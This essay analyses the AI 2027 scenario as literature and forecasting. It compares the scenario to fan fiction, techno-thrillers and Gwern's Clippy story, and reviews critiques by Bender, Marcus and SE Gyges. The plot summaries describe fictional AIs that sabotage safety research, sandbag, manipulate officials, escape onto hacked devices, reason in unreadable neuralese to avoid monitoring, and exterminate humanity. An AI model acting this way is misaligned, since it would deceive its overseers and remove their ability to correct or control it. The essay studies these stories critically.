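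A rebuttal set in the world of *AI 2027* usually changes one event and keeps the rest, including the speed at which the AI improves. Ten such branches may therefore look like ten independent opinions about the future, although they share most of their assumptions. Lunt's list has less of this problem because a list of predictions doesn't need fictional elements such as OpenBrain.

### *AI 2027* beside *Friendship Is Optimal*

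In a footnote to *AGI probably not 2027*, SE Gyges writes that *AI 2027*, as literature, "owes a great debt to fan fiction" and in many ways resembles *Friendship Is Optimal*. SE Gyges doesn't list the resemblances, and the comparison is a minor point in the critique, which mainly argues that the scenario works as a sales pitch for OpenAI.

In both *AI 2027* and *Friendship Is Optimal*, a company builds an AI that becomes too powerful for it to control. The people in charge have been warned, but they continue partly because they fear somebody else's AI. Both stories end with machines rebuilding the solar system. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI keeps bioengineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". They sit in imitation offices and approve of everything they see, which satisfies some of the AI's drives. They resemble the made-to-order companions in CelestAI's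 game in *Friendship Is Optimal*.

| | *Friendship Is Optimal* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed material | A cartoon, and ideas about AI from LessWrong | The AI industry of early 2025, and many of the same ideas |
| Source of the AI's goal | One programmer writes it down | Training produces it, and nobody can inspect it |
| Main characters | Individuals deciding whether to upload | A company, its AI models and two governments |
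| Why people don't stop the AI | Its users are happy and it makes money | Officials fear losing the lead to China |
| What would count against it | Faults in the story or in its reasoning | Those, and also events that don't match its dates and figures |

The most important difference is probably where the AI's goal comes from. Iceman retracted his story on the grounds that language models are nothing like CelestAI. That objection does little to weaken *AI 2027*, which is about language models. Similar stories can depend on different claims about AI, so readers have to check each story's claims separately.

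The word "debt" also suggests borrowing, but SE Gyges offers no evidence that Kokotajlo's team borrowed anything from the pony story. Both works came out of a circle of people who had discussed superintelligence for years, which would explain the likeness just as well. A commenter on *GPT-5 writing a singularity scenario* who keeps track of the best stories about AI takeover ranked *AI 2027* first for a time. The commenter still called it "a very different kind of story" from the earlier favorites, since a team had written it for the public as a study of the future.

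The resemblance to fan fiction grows towards the end of *AI 2027*. One reader who agreed with parts of SE Gyges's critique found the scenario "more fanficy" the closer it got to the singularity, the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. The reader also thought that life in the scenario stayed too normal. One of its authors was sympathetic to this second complaint, and replied that superintelligence would probably bring many strange things the team couldn't include because nobody had imagined them yet. Once the team could no longer just extend existing trends, it presumably relied more on ideas its circle already had, which are also the ideas in *Friendship Is Optimal*.

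### Bender's argument

Emily Bender's comparison to fan fiction is about credibility. In April 2025, she called *AI 2027* "bad fan fiction" on her podcast with Hanna. That September, in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction* (Bender, 2025), she withdrew the word "bad". Fan fiction can be excellent, she writes, and she can't judge how good an example the scenario is because she doesn't belong to this fandom. She now prefers to call it dishonest or disguised fan fiction.

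Bender argues that *AI 2027* is a derivative work. In her account, Bostrom and other thinkers, whom she calls TESCREALists after an acronym for seven movements that include transhumanism, rationalism and longtermism, have laid out an imaginary world with its own logic. *AI 2027* borrows that world and depends on readers already knowing it to make sense. Yet she says it presents itself as original and as non-fiction, in order to influence policymakers.

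The claim about origins is largely right. Bostrom wrote about superintelligence and AI with unwanted goals long before 2025, and one of the scenario's writers used to work at MIRI. But much of the material comes from elsewhere, including the figures on computing power, the American limits on chip exports and the RAND scale for how well a company protects its secrets.

A newcomer would get stuck in fewer places than Bender implies. Boxes in the text explain how companies train a language model, why they can't confirm that the training worked, and what it means for research to go 50 percent faster. A few terms are unexplained. For example, OpenBrain's researchers wonder whether their model has learned honesty as an "instrumental" goal (a means to something else) or a "terminal" one (pursued for its own sake), but a newcomer could miss that distinction and still follow the story.

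However, readers can follow a story without finding it plausible, and Bender has a better case about plausibility. Someone who has read about runaway AI progress for ten years may accept a sudden jump in the plot that a newcomer would question. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, identifies such a jump in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that the scenario assumes, without saying so, that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. If ordinary people and rival companies also had strong AI, the takeover would be much harder. Buterin could notice this without being hostile to the whole subject, by reading the plot closely and asking what the other characters were doing.

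Even if Bender is right that the scenario leans on a shared imaginary world, the scenario could still be true. Every research field builds on premises that its members no longer argue for. A paper on a new vaccine assumes that germs cause disease. A reader who had never heard of germs would find the paper incoherent, but it could still be correct. Similarly, whether AI can take over most of the work of AI research doesn't depend on which philosopher wrote about it first.

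Bender could answer that germ theory earned acceptance because doctors and chemists who wanted it to be wrong tried to refute it and failed. In April 2025, the idea that AI would soon multiply the speed of AI research had far less evidence behind it, and many of the people who found it obvious knew one another. This is a good reason to ask for evidence for each premise, but not to reject them all together, as people may do when they hear the label "fan fiction". She uses the label broadly enough to cover a Google DeepMind paper on dangerous capabilities, so it seems to have more to do with the premises than with storytelling.

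*AI 2027* also states many of its premises openly, which counts against the charge of disguise. The team published supplements on when AI will reach certain abilities, how fast it will improve after that, how much computing power there will be, and what goals AI systems might have. On the podcast, Hanna asked where the figure for training OpenBrain's next model came from and saw no sources, but a footnote in that passage leads to the supplement on computing power. The same team wrote that supplement, so it isn't independent support, but a sceptic can go through the estimate and say which step is wrong.

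AI 2027 openly calls OpenBrain fictional and describes predicting superhuman AI as an impossible task. But it also gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", and its polished website looks more like a research report than a novel. Bender is right that a busy official could come away more certain than the authors are.

### Rational fiction and the Harry Potter story

Some people first encountered the world that Bender describes through literal fan fiction. In rational fiction, a genre that includes a lot of fan fiction, characters solve problems by explicit reasoning within consistent rules. The genre's best-known work is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky published in parts from 2010 to 2015. In it, Harry's adoptive father is a scientist, and Harry runs experiments to find out how magic works.

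The story teaches habits of thought that Yudkowsky also recommends in his essays, such as making a prediction before looking at the result, but it isn't about AI. He published it under the pen name Less Wrong, so a curious reader who searched for the author would have found the forum of that name, where people were discussing the dangers of AI.

Near the end of Yudkowsky's serial fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Harry is apparently at Voldemort's mercy. Yudkowsky gave readers sixty hours to find a way out using only what Harry already had and knew. If they failed, he would publish a shorter and sadder ending. They succeeded, and the story went on. Kokotajlo's team later asked something rather similar of its critics. But nobody can check a proposed escape from a superintelligence the way Yudkowsky could check his readers' answers, against rules of magic he had set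 himself.

People who work on AI risk often say the Harry Potter story led them to the field. It comes up in surveys that asked LessWrong users how they found the site, and in a 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, that asked people working on long-term risks what had led them to that work. The answers are good evidence that many of these people read the story and remember it as important, but much weaker evidence that it caused them to get involved.

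The main difficulty is estimating how many of the story's readers would have found LessWrong without it. Anyone willing to read hundreds of thousands of words about a boy who does experiments would probably have liked the forum anyway. Suppose that 100 of 500 people in a survey say they found the forum through the story, but 60 of those would have found it within a year or two through a friend or a link. The story then accounts for 40 arrivals, or 8 percent of the group rather than 20 percent. That result depends on the invented figure of 60, and people can't reliably report whether they would have found the forum anyway.

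Such surveys also reach only people who came to the forum and stayed. Readers who found the story preachy and avoided everything connected with it don't fill in the forum's questionnaire. Those who do may have had several influences, such as a friend who lent them the story and later took them to a meeting, and they may credit whichever they enjoyed most. A better test would be to give the story to a randomly chosen half of a large group of students and count how many in each half had taken up the subject some years later.

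## What scenario writing takes from the techno-thriller

The plot and prose of *AI 2027* draw more on the techno-thriller than on fan fiction, although readers treat it a little like fan fiction. A techno-thriller is a suspense novel about states, armies or companies that gains credibility from accurate technical detail. Each chapter typically opens with a date or a time. The reader watches from inside a ministry, a submarine or a company, and learns details such as the exact range of a missile. Spies steal something important, a deadline approaches, and tired officials meet to make a decision without enough information.

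Accurate technical detail can make a story's other claims seem more credible. A novelist who is right about sonar seems likely to be right about the submarine's captain too, although knowing about sonar doesn't help predict whether the captain will disobey orders. AI scenarios have the same problem when they put accurate facts about computer chips next to guesses about presidents.

### From *The Battle of Dorking* to *Ghost Fleet*

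Soldiers were writing such fiction long before anyone called it a techno-thriller. In 1871, just after Prussia and its allies had beaten France, the British army engineer George Chesney published *The Battle of Dorking*. In the story, an old man tells his grandchildren how a German-speaking army landed in England fifty years earlier and defeated a brave but badly supplied force of volunteers south of London. Chesney wanted the government to reform the army. His story gave little reason to think that Germany would invade, but readers who knew the volunteers could judge whether they would run out of food.

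William Le Queux wrote *The Invasion of 1910* for the *Daily Mail*, which serialized it in 1906. Lord Roberts, a retired field marshal who was campaigning for compulsory military service, helped him plan the German advance. The newspaper's owner reportedly changed the route so that the invaders would march through towns with more potential readers.

Le Queux also wrote about a large network of imaginary German spies in Britain. After his *Spies of the Kaiser* came out in 1909, readers sent him reports of suspicious foreigners, and a War Office official used such reports to persuade a government committee that the danger was real. The committee's advice led to the creation of the Secret Service Bureau, the forerunner of MI5 and MI6. Germany did have a few agents in Britain, mostly watching the navy, but nothing like the network in the novels. Many of the people who wrote to Le Queux were probably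 looking for spies because they had read him, even though their letters looked like independent evidence for his stories.

The retired NATO commander John Hackett and several colleagues wrote *The Third World War* (1978), an invented history of a war that breaks out in August 1985. Hackett wanted NATO to spend more on conventional forces. Tom Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* (1986) covers a similar war as a novel, with heroes and dialogue. Clancy and his collaborator Larry Bond played out some of the naval battles with *Harpoon*, a war game Bond had designed.

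*Ghost Fleet* (2015), by the political scientist P. W. Singer and the former defence reporter August Cole, is about a war in which China seizes Hawaii. Many of its several hundred endnotes document that a weapon or gadget in the story exists or is under development. Singer and Cole call this kind of writing "useful fiction" and promote it to the military, for which they write stories and run workshops. Evidence that engineers have built an electromagnetic gun, however, doesn't show that China would attack Hawaii.

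Chesney and Hackett described disasters they wanted readers to prevent, and Kokotajlo's team wrote *AI 2027* in a similar spirit. In a footnote, they deny that they are passing off a recommendation as a prediction to make it come true, and say they hope what they depict doesn't happen.

### The plot through both endings

The story begins in mid-2025 with AI assistants that can order a burrito but often bungle the job. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research, because each model can then speed up work on the next one. By early 2026, Agent-1 makes the company's progress on algorithms 50 percent faster. China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, begins to merge his country's AI researchers into a single effort around DeepCent. His spies think they can steal an OpenBrain model, but perhaps only once, so they must choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for something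 better.

They wait and take Agent-2 in February 2027. In March, OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By June, most of the company's human researchers have little left to contribute, and they wake each morning to another week's worth of progress. In July, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people in all areas, and sells a cheaper version to the public.

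Agent-4 arrives in September and is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a human. Agent-4 is also misaligned, because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and OpenBrain could check its honesty only in a narrow area. Agent-4 therefore plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

Agent-3, whose job includes testing Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some of the safety research. Noise should make a model worse if it is doing its best, so Agent-4 may have been using some of its ability for sabotage. This and other warning signs don't prove it. Someone leaks the safety team's memo to *The New York Times*, and the White House sets up a joint committee with the company. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two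 months behind.

In the first ending the team wrote, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain's quick fixes make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which becomes the favourite adviser of senior officials. Agent-5 is extremely good at lobbying and office politics, though it doesn't hypnotize anyone. It and its Chinese counterpart each persuade their own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and so win permission to build vast numbers of robots. In 2029, the two AIs propose a peace treaty that would replace them both with a single new AI, Consensus-1. People celebrate, unaware that Consensus-1 will serve the aims of the two AIs that designed it. In mid-2030, when the remaining humans are in the way of its factories and solar panels, Consensus-1 kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

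In the hopeful ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, so humanity survives because two members change their minds. OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, brings in outside researchers, and questions the copies separately. The copies contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. It then builds Safer-1, which has to reason in plain English. Safer-1 speeds up research only about 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and it is still misaligned, but the staff can read its thoughts and catch it if it plots. By studying it, they learn how to train a successor that has the goals they intended.

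OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay. To make up for this, the President uses emergency powers to sell it most of its American rivals' computers, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. China doesn't slow down, and its AI betrays the country in a secret deal with the American AI in return for a share of outer space. By 2030, poverty is disappearing, a bloodless coup has overthrown the Chinese government, the United States dominates a new world government, and a very small group of people controls the AI.

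### How the team wrote it

Kokotajlo ended *What 2026 Looks Like* at 2026 because he "chickened out" of going further, according to his introduction, which a reader named Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote the sequel, *AI 2027*, with a team, and they drafted it one period at a time. This gives some protection against bending the story towards a chosen ending, but less after a restart, because the writers then know how the last draft came out. The website mentions one restart, but the introduction to the printed edition mentions many.

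The team's tabletop exercises helped them in much the same way that *Harpoon* helped Clancy and Bond. Kokotajlo and his coauthors compare predicting what a superhuman AI would do to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The exercises made them decide what the AI actually does, when it would have been easier to write only that it finds some way to win. Such a game can expose a hole in a plan or show that players find a move tempting, but it is a poor guide to how often a real government would make that move.

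Scott Alexander's rewriting probably accounts for much of the pace and irony. The scenario puts "responsibly" in quotation marks when OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2. A one-line paragraph, "It gets caught," follows a long account of how Agent-4 deceives its makers. After the vote to carry on, readers learn in a similar one-line paragraph that the problem was real and the fixes didn't work.

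In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander admits he is sceptical of an important step in the later plot, in which AIs rapidly fill the world with robot factories. A precedent for rapid growth is Willow Run, a bomber plant that Ford built for the American government in the Second World War. Three years after the government's request, it was producing a bomber an hour. *AI 2027* supposes that a superintelligence could manage a comparable change in one year. Alexander defers to his coauthors, who had studied the question, and says that he can object only on "vague heuristics". The narrative describes the factories in the same confident present tense as everything else, so a reader can't tell which steps its authors doubted.

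AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) brings back the cast of an earlier scenario, as many thrillers do. This time OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. The change reflects the start of 2026, when several real companies were competing for the lead.

### One chapter up close

Most of the genre's devices appear in one short chapter of *AI 2027*, "February 2027: China Steals Agent-2". OpenBrain shows its new model to the National Security Council, and AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. A staffer writes a memo with options from business as usual to nationalizing the company. The President listens to his advisers from the tech industry and only adds some security requirements to a contract. The next paragraph begins, "The changes come too late." Early one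 morning, an AI that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer, and by the end of the chapter the US and China are moving forces around Taiwan.

*AI 2027* doesn't name the spy, whom a novelist would probably have followed, and it refers to the President, the General Secretary and OpenBrain's chief executive only by their jobs. It also has very little dialogue. In these respects the scenario is closer to Hackett's invented history than to Clancy. It has the suspense of a thriller but no hero whose survival readers can count on.

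Readers can open a box that gives the exact specifications. The weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, take up about 3 terabytes. An insider's login gives the thieves access to about 25 servers, of a real Nvidia model named in the box, and each server leaks about 4 percent of the file. That is 120 gigabytes, which takes two minutes to send at 1 gigabyte per second. Sending from all 25 servers at once would use about a quarter of the data centre's outgoing capacity, the sort of spike the thieves want to avoid. Sending from one server at a time would use about 1 percent and take 50 minutes, well within the two hours the team allows.

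The arithmetic therefore works, but it shows only how quickly thieves who are already inside could get the file out. The doubtful parts of the chapter are whether China would have a suitable insider and whether its leaders would order the theft that month, and the later plot depends on these far more than on the speed of the servers. Readers impressed by the server calculations may trust the political assumptions more than they should.

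The footnotes in *AI 2027* also mix evidence and invention. One cites a real RAND report on protecting model weights. Another counts the people, apart from spies, who have full knowledge of Agent-2: 200 at OpenBrain, 10 of whom work on alignment, and 50 government officials. Nobody could know these figures in advance, though putting 10 of the 200 on alignment illustrates the company's priorities. A third note names the type of contract under which the Pentagon hires OpenBrain. *AI 2027* admits in that note that it is not at all confident about this and "chose something specific for the sake of concreteness". The printed edition puts many of the notes in the margin, where readers are fairly likely to see them, but someone reading quickly for the plot will take in the contract and miss the admission.

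On the website, a panel beside the text updates its figures as the reader scrolls, and Kokotajlo mentioned it when he urged people to read the story there. The changing figures work a little like the countdown in a thriller, but they also look like measurements. A chart at the end of the chapters on 2026 gives OpenBrain an annual revenue of 35 billion dollars and a power requirement of 6 gigawatts. Neither figure has a range, though the team thought that progress in 2027 could be several times faster or slower than the story describes. At least one other chart is labeled more carefully, with its 2024 figures marked as an estimate and its 2027 figures as a projection.

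### A takeover story with hidden links

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Gwern, 2022) had already combined a story with research in a different way. Its headings run from "1 Second" to "1 Century" instead of giving dates. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts an experiment to satisfy a reviewer and goes out to the bars. Overnight, the experiment produces an AI with a concept of itself. The AI reads an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy that makes paperclips, and notices that Clippy's circumstances match its own.

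The AI gives itself a tiny chance of being Clippy. The reward for taking over the world would be so large that even this chance starts to affect its choices, and each Clippy-like choice is further evidence that it is Clippy. It breaks out through a badly written website, steals cryptocurrency, rents computers and infects about a billion devices. The government has a much larger AI, which is safe but slow because humans check its work. Clippy destroys the government's AI while the staff are checking its warning a second time. Humanity is finished by the end of the month, and the story's headings for the year, the decade and the century have no text under them.

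Gwern's stated purpose was to "stretch your imagination", using only kinds of AI research that already existed in 2022. The page hides its links until the reader reaches the end because, as Gwern explained on LessWrong, readers were meant to dismiss the technical language as made up, then go back and discover the papers behind it. Gwern also suspected that far fewer people would read the story twice than planned. Another commenter guessed that ten people would skim it for every one who read it twice.

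Learning that the papers are real is a reason to stop calling the story technobabble, but a much weaker reason to believe the plot. At one point Clippy buys a lot of computing power and uses it for search, which means trying out many possible moves before choosing one. According to the story, ten times as much computing adds perhaps 200 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare their strength. A player's expected score against an opponent rated *d* points lower is

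1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

An advantage of 200 points turns an even contest into about a 76 percent chance of winning, if we ignore draws. Clippy has a hundred times as much computing as before, so it would gain 400 points and win about 91 percent of the time. That is a reasonable calculation for a board game, and research on game-playing programs can support it. The story then applies the idea to any "game", including the search for security flaws in software, and Clippy soon finds a flaw in Linux that gives it access to a billion devices. This step needs evidence that extra search helps as much with finding bugs, and that such a bug exists.

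When Gwern posted the story on LessWrong, readers argued over what the links proved. One was impressed that they led to clear examples of feasibility "in every single example". Another, LGS, objected that many of them did not support the sentences they were attached to, such as the one to MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. Gwern's AI learns "implicit tree search", meaning it looks several moves ahead inside its own network without a programmer adding a search procedure, but LGS pointed out that MuZero's programmers did add one.

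The commenter nostalgebraist replied that MuZero's training teaches the network to predict what the added search will recommend, so the network could have learned to do some searching itself. LGS answered that this shows at most an attempt to learn to search, and offered to change position if someone showed that the network beats humans at Go without the added search. They agreed about how MuZero works but disagreed about whether it supported the story, a dispute that a reader would miss by checking only that the paper exists.

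A third commenter called the links a "Gish Gallop", the debater's trick of making more arguments than an opponent has time to answer. Someone replied that a Gish gallop consists of separate arguments, whereas Gwern's links support the successive steps of one argument. That is a fair defence of Gwern's honesty, but it also means that a bad link does more damage, because the plot depends on each step and one failure can be enough to stop it.

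Some steps matter less than others. One reader complained about a reference to "grokking", in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later suddenly learns the general rule. The AI has to improve suddenly for the plot to work, but almost any sudden improvement would have done. If the paper on grokking turned out to be wrong, Gwern could replace it and keep the rest of the plot. Readers can test how much any citation in a scenario matters by asking what would happen to the story without it.

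### Marcus's charge

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises AI 2027 as fiction and suggests that Netflix should buy the rights. He objects that it is written like a thriller but made to look like science, with interactive graphs and many citations. He compares it to the work of Michael Crichton, who wrote *Jurassic Park*. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him identify the literary techniques that, in Marcus's view, hide gaps in the argument.

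One of these techniques is to change the subject. Marcus says the scenario doesn't explain how OpenBrain built Agent-3. Instead, readers learn about Agent-3 second-hand, from a President who has seen it in a briefing. This criticism is unfair in the case of Agent-3, because two boxes in an earlier chapter describe the methods used to build it. Marcus dismisses these methods as "science fiction mumbo jumbo".

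One of the methods is "neuralese", in which a model reasons by taking as input the lists of several thousand numbers that its own network produces. The language models of 2025 reasoned by writing text and reading it back. If a model chooses each word or word fragment from a list of 100,000, each choice carries log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits of information. With neuralese, a model could keep perhaps a thousand times more of its thinking from one step to the next, but people could no longer read its reasoning.

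Researchers at Meta published a version of this idea in 2024, so it isn't mumbo jumbo. Kokotajlo's team says that, as far as it knew, no leading company had yet used the idea in its best models, probably because it makes training less efficient. The team's forecast that the benefits will outweigh the lost efficiency by April 2027 is a guess. The step also fails the replacement test that grokking passes. The team suggests substitutes, such as an artificial language that people can't follow, but concedes that if AIs keep reasoning in mostly honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

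Marcus's criticism is stronger when applied to Agent-4. The scenario attributes this AI to "substantial algorithmic strides" by Agent-3 and never describes them, but it does say that Agent-4 is about 4,000 times less efficient than the human brain in its use of computing power. The team could hardly describe discoveries that nobody has made. Still, the number makes the passage sound better informed just where it stops explaining, whereas accurate sonar details in a novel at least teach the reader something about submarines.

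He also objects that the language starts out neutral and later becomes emotional and human. The early chapters put words such as "goals" and "drives" in quotation marks, but by September 2027 Agent-4 "likes" succeeding at tasks and resembles a chief executive who resents regulation. The same sentence includes a warning about anthropomorphizing, but the warning is easy to forget because readers have to follow Agent-4 as a character for the rest of the story.

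Kokotajlo and his coauthors defend the form by arguing that it makes vague claims concrete. They say that filling in the whole picture showed them questions and connections they had missed, and that it lets other people see where they disagree. Alexander puts more weight on the supplements, which he says turn a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". In the same general discussion of the project, he said that many people seemed to have missed the supplements. For those readers, the graphs and notes made the story look researched, as Marcus says, but the research itself did not help convince them.

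Marcus calls the appendix on coding "thoughtful" and says it makes a decent case that AI could code better than any human by 2027. He adds that only one of its forecasts gives this even a 50 percent chance by then, and that the story's ending depends on much more than coding. The other supplements cover some of the rest, but none is about how a committee of officials and executives would vote on Agent-4, and in the story that vote decides whether nearly everyone dies.

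## How plot shapes the picture of competition and danger

In *AI 2027*, a committee of ten decides the fate of the world by choosing between two options, with a rival two months behind. This suits a story, because a plot needs a competitor, a reason to hurry, a decision, and few enough characters for readers to keep track of. Writers of AI scenarios have to supply these whether or not the real situation has them, and each affects what readers are likely to believe about the danger.

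OpenBrain's closest competitor is Chinese. If it were Californian, the practical lesson would be different, because Congress can order two American companies to run the same safety tests, so that neither loses ground to the other by running them. Nobody can give that order to both an American and a Chinese company. The foreign rival therefore makes regulation look like a handicap, whereas a domestic rival would make it look like an obvious remedy. Both kinds of rivalry exist in reality. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

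A short deadline rules out slow remedies. Because DeepCent is only two months behind, the committee can't wait for a treaty, a new law or five years of research, and readers who follow the debate may stop considering these options too. But the two-month gap is a guess, and with a two-year lead the same ten people would have had time to investigate Agent-4 and much less reason to disagree.

The vote puts the whole choice into one meeting. Companies and governments more often make such choices gradually, through budgets, hiring and the wording of contracts, and the people involved may never learn which decision mattered. A single vote also encourages extreme endings, because the story would be anticlimactic if both options led to slightly disappointing outcomes. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a critique from a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls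 *AI 2027* "speculative science fiction" and contrasts its two endings, one in which a benevolent AI makes life wonderful and one in which an AI goes on to dominate the galaxy.

The scenario's small cast leaves out nearly everyone. In July 2027, OpenBrain starts selling an AI that can do most office work. SE Gyges, the blogger who compared the scenario to fan fiction, complained that the text moves on to new apps, video games and start-ups, although the sudden loss of most white-collar jobs would be one of the largest events in history. A defender of the scenario answered that only about four months pass between that release and the committee's decision, too little time for widespread disorder. But four months is long enough for strikes, lawsuits and hearings in Congress, and none of these affects the plot.

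### Why the rival is China

SE Gyges argues that the rivalry with China drives *AI 2027* and determines its message. The text mentions OpenBrain more than a hundred times, and the only named competitor is DeepCent, which always lags behind. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete with the real OpenAI for money and staff, have no named counterparts. China's AI is misaligned in both endings, and only the American one ever turns out safe. Readers who want AI to be safe and readers who want America to win can therefore support the same policy. SE Gyges doubts that this is a coincidence and thinks officials will conclude that America must win the race.

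This description of the story is mostly accurate. Other American companies do appear in the hopeful ending, but only when they lose most of their computers to OpenBrain. A defender explained that these rivals matter less because their models are weaker and do less to speed up research. That explanation is consistent with the story, but Kokotajlo's team decided how far behind the rivals would be.

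The plot runs against SE Gyges's reading. Racing kills everyone in the first ending, while in the hopeful one America slows down although China doesn't, and still comes out ahead. If the plot supports any policy, it is slowing down even when the other side won't. The team disclaims any recommendation in a footnote, and Kokotajlo has said that the scenario depicts an incompetent government in the grip of corporate lobbyists, not how a competent one would behave.

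Two attentive readers can still draw opposite lessons from this plot. Let *p* be the chance that an AI built in a hurry turns on everyone, and *s* the smaller chance if its makers slow down. Let *q* be the chance that slowing down lets the rival overtake with a hurried AI of its own. Finally, let *c* be how bad it would be to live under the rival's obedient AI, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1 (as bad as extinction). If racing guarantees the lead, the expected harm from racing is simply *p*, and the expected harm from slowing down is

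(1 − *q*)*s* + *q*[*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*].

Suppose *q* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.5. A reader who believes in Agent-4 might set *p* at 0.7 and *s* at 0.2, which gives an expected harm of about 0.40 for slowing down and 0.70 for racing. A reader who agrees about China but finds the scheming AI far-fetched might set *p* at 0.05 and *s* at 0.02. The expected harm is then about 0.17 for slowing down and only 0.05 for racing. The thriller chapters make the spies very easy to believe in, and someone who believes in the spies and the troop movements but not the misaligned AI will conclude that America should hurry.

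Kokotajlo's team can also answer that US officials saw a race with China long before *AI 2027*. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by another former OpenAI employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, made the race central to the case for building superintelligence. But many officials had thought of AI as one important technology among several, rather like drones. *AI 2027* told them that the winner might control the future, which could strengthen their existing belief that the United States was in a race.

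SE Gyges thinks the only sensible response to an arms race is to refuse to take part, and that people should stop predicting arms races because the predictions tend to come true. By that standard, even the hopeful ending involves very little change, since officials listen somewhat more to the safety staff while the same company keeps building the same kind of machine.

### The story as a pitch to investors

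SE Gyges also reads *AI 2027* as OpenAI's pitch to investors. In 2025, the company expected to lose about 8 billion dollars and was trying to raise 40 billion, enough to cover five years of losses at that rate. SE Gyges doubted that ChatGPT subscriptions could close the gap, because competitors offered similar products at similar prices. Investors would have to believe that further research would lead to something vastly more profitable. In *AI 2027* it does, and by October 2027 OpenBrain is worth 8 trillion dollars and takes in 191 billion a year.

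SE Gyges thinks that Kokotajlo, though well-intentioned, absorbed OpenAI's assumptions during his years inside the company, among people working out how it could win. Gyges does not claim that OpenAI paid for the scenario. As evidence, Gyges cites three open questions on which the scenario assumes the answer OpenAI would prefer: whether test scores predict usefulness, whether coding assistants greatly speed up research, and whether computing power decides who leads.

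Kokotajlo's own history counts against this. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he stood to lose millions of dollars in shares. Most of his coauthors never worked there. Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, and someone who knew him at the time recalls that his views were already broadly similar. SE Gyges replied that the general idea of self-improving AI is old, but that the scenario's business setting closely resembles OpenAI's. SE Gyges also later acknowledged a mistake in one of the critique's examples, which had treated the 50 percent faster progress of early 2026 as a lead over competitors. The figure compares OpenBrain with an imaginary OpenBrain that has no AI assistants.

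The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because fast progress in AI is good news for whichever company leads. A forecaster with no connection to OpenAI who expected fast progress would give much the same answers. The details that favour OpenAI over other American companies are stronger evidence, especially the missing rivals and OpenBrain's comfortable lead over them, though a writer trying to keep the cast small would make those choices too. A pitch to investors also would not normally include an ending in which the company's product kills people.

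### JD Vance and the pause

One reader of *AI 2027*, Vice President JD Vance, was in a position to act on it as the Trump administration's point person on AI at the time. He was the next guest on *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat's podcast after Kokotajlo. In Kokotajlo's May 2025 episode, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) introduced him by asking how fast the AI revolution was really happening and when Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, would be fully operational.

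Metacast's transcript *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* shows what preceded the exchange people later argued about. Vance was fairly relaxed about jobs. He said cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work, and that AI might let truck drivers get more sleep. He worried more about teenagers growing attached to chatbots, a world without cybersecurity, and interference with communications in space. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," he added. Douthat then asked whether the American government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" Americans might then, he said, find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

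SE Gyges took this as proof that the scenario had backfired. If it was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it had failed completely, because Vance saw a pause mainly as something that could hurt America. Another participant in the same online discussion drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that Washington's usual attitude to any new technology is that America must beat China, yet a vice president had treated a pause as a real option and raised a reasonable question about it. SE Gyges answered that when officials see a choice between pausing and beating China, they will reject the pause every time.

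The outcome Vance feared, life under a superintelligence that obeys Beijing, doesn't happen in either ending. China's AI betrays China in both. The race in the plot may have made a stronger impression on him than the warning about misaligned AI. It is equally possible that he already held his view of China and the scenario didn't change it. His remarks about truck drivers suggest that he had not adopted the scenario's picture of the economy, in which AI does most jobs within a few years.

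One interview can't settle which of these is right, because nobody knows what Vance would have said if he had never read *AI 2027*. His answer also wasn't entirely spontaneous, since Douthat raised the pause and mentioned the arms race in the same question. And a politician speaking on the record has reasons not to say he would let China go first. Vance then said he hoped the new Pope would provide moral leadership on AI, because the American government was not equipped to.

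He was still uneasy the following year. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports a September interview with a Christian podcaster and contrasts his tone with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres. In the interview, he worried about some uses of AI and about people treating it as a person, which doesn't help decide between the two readings of what he said about a pause.

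### The race as a political story

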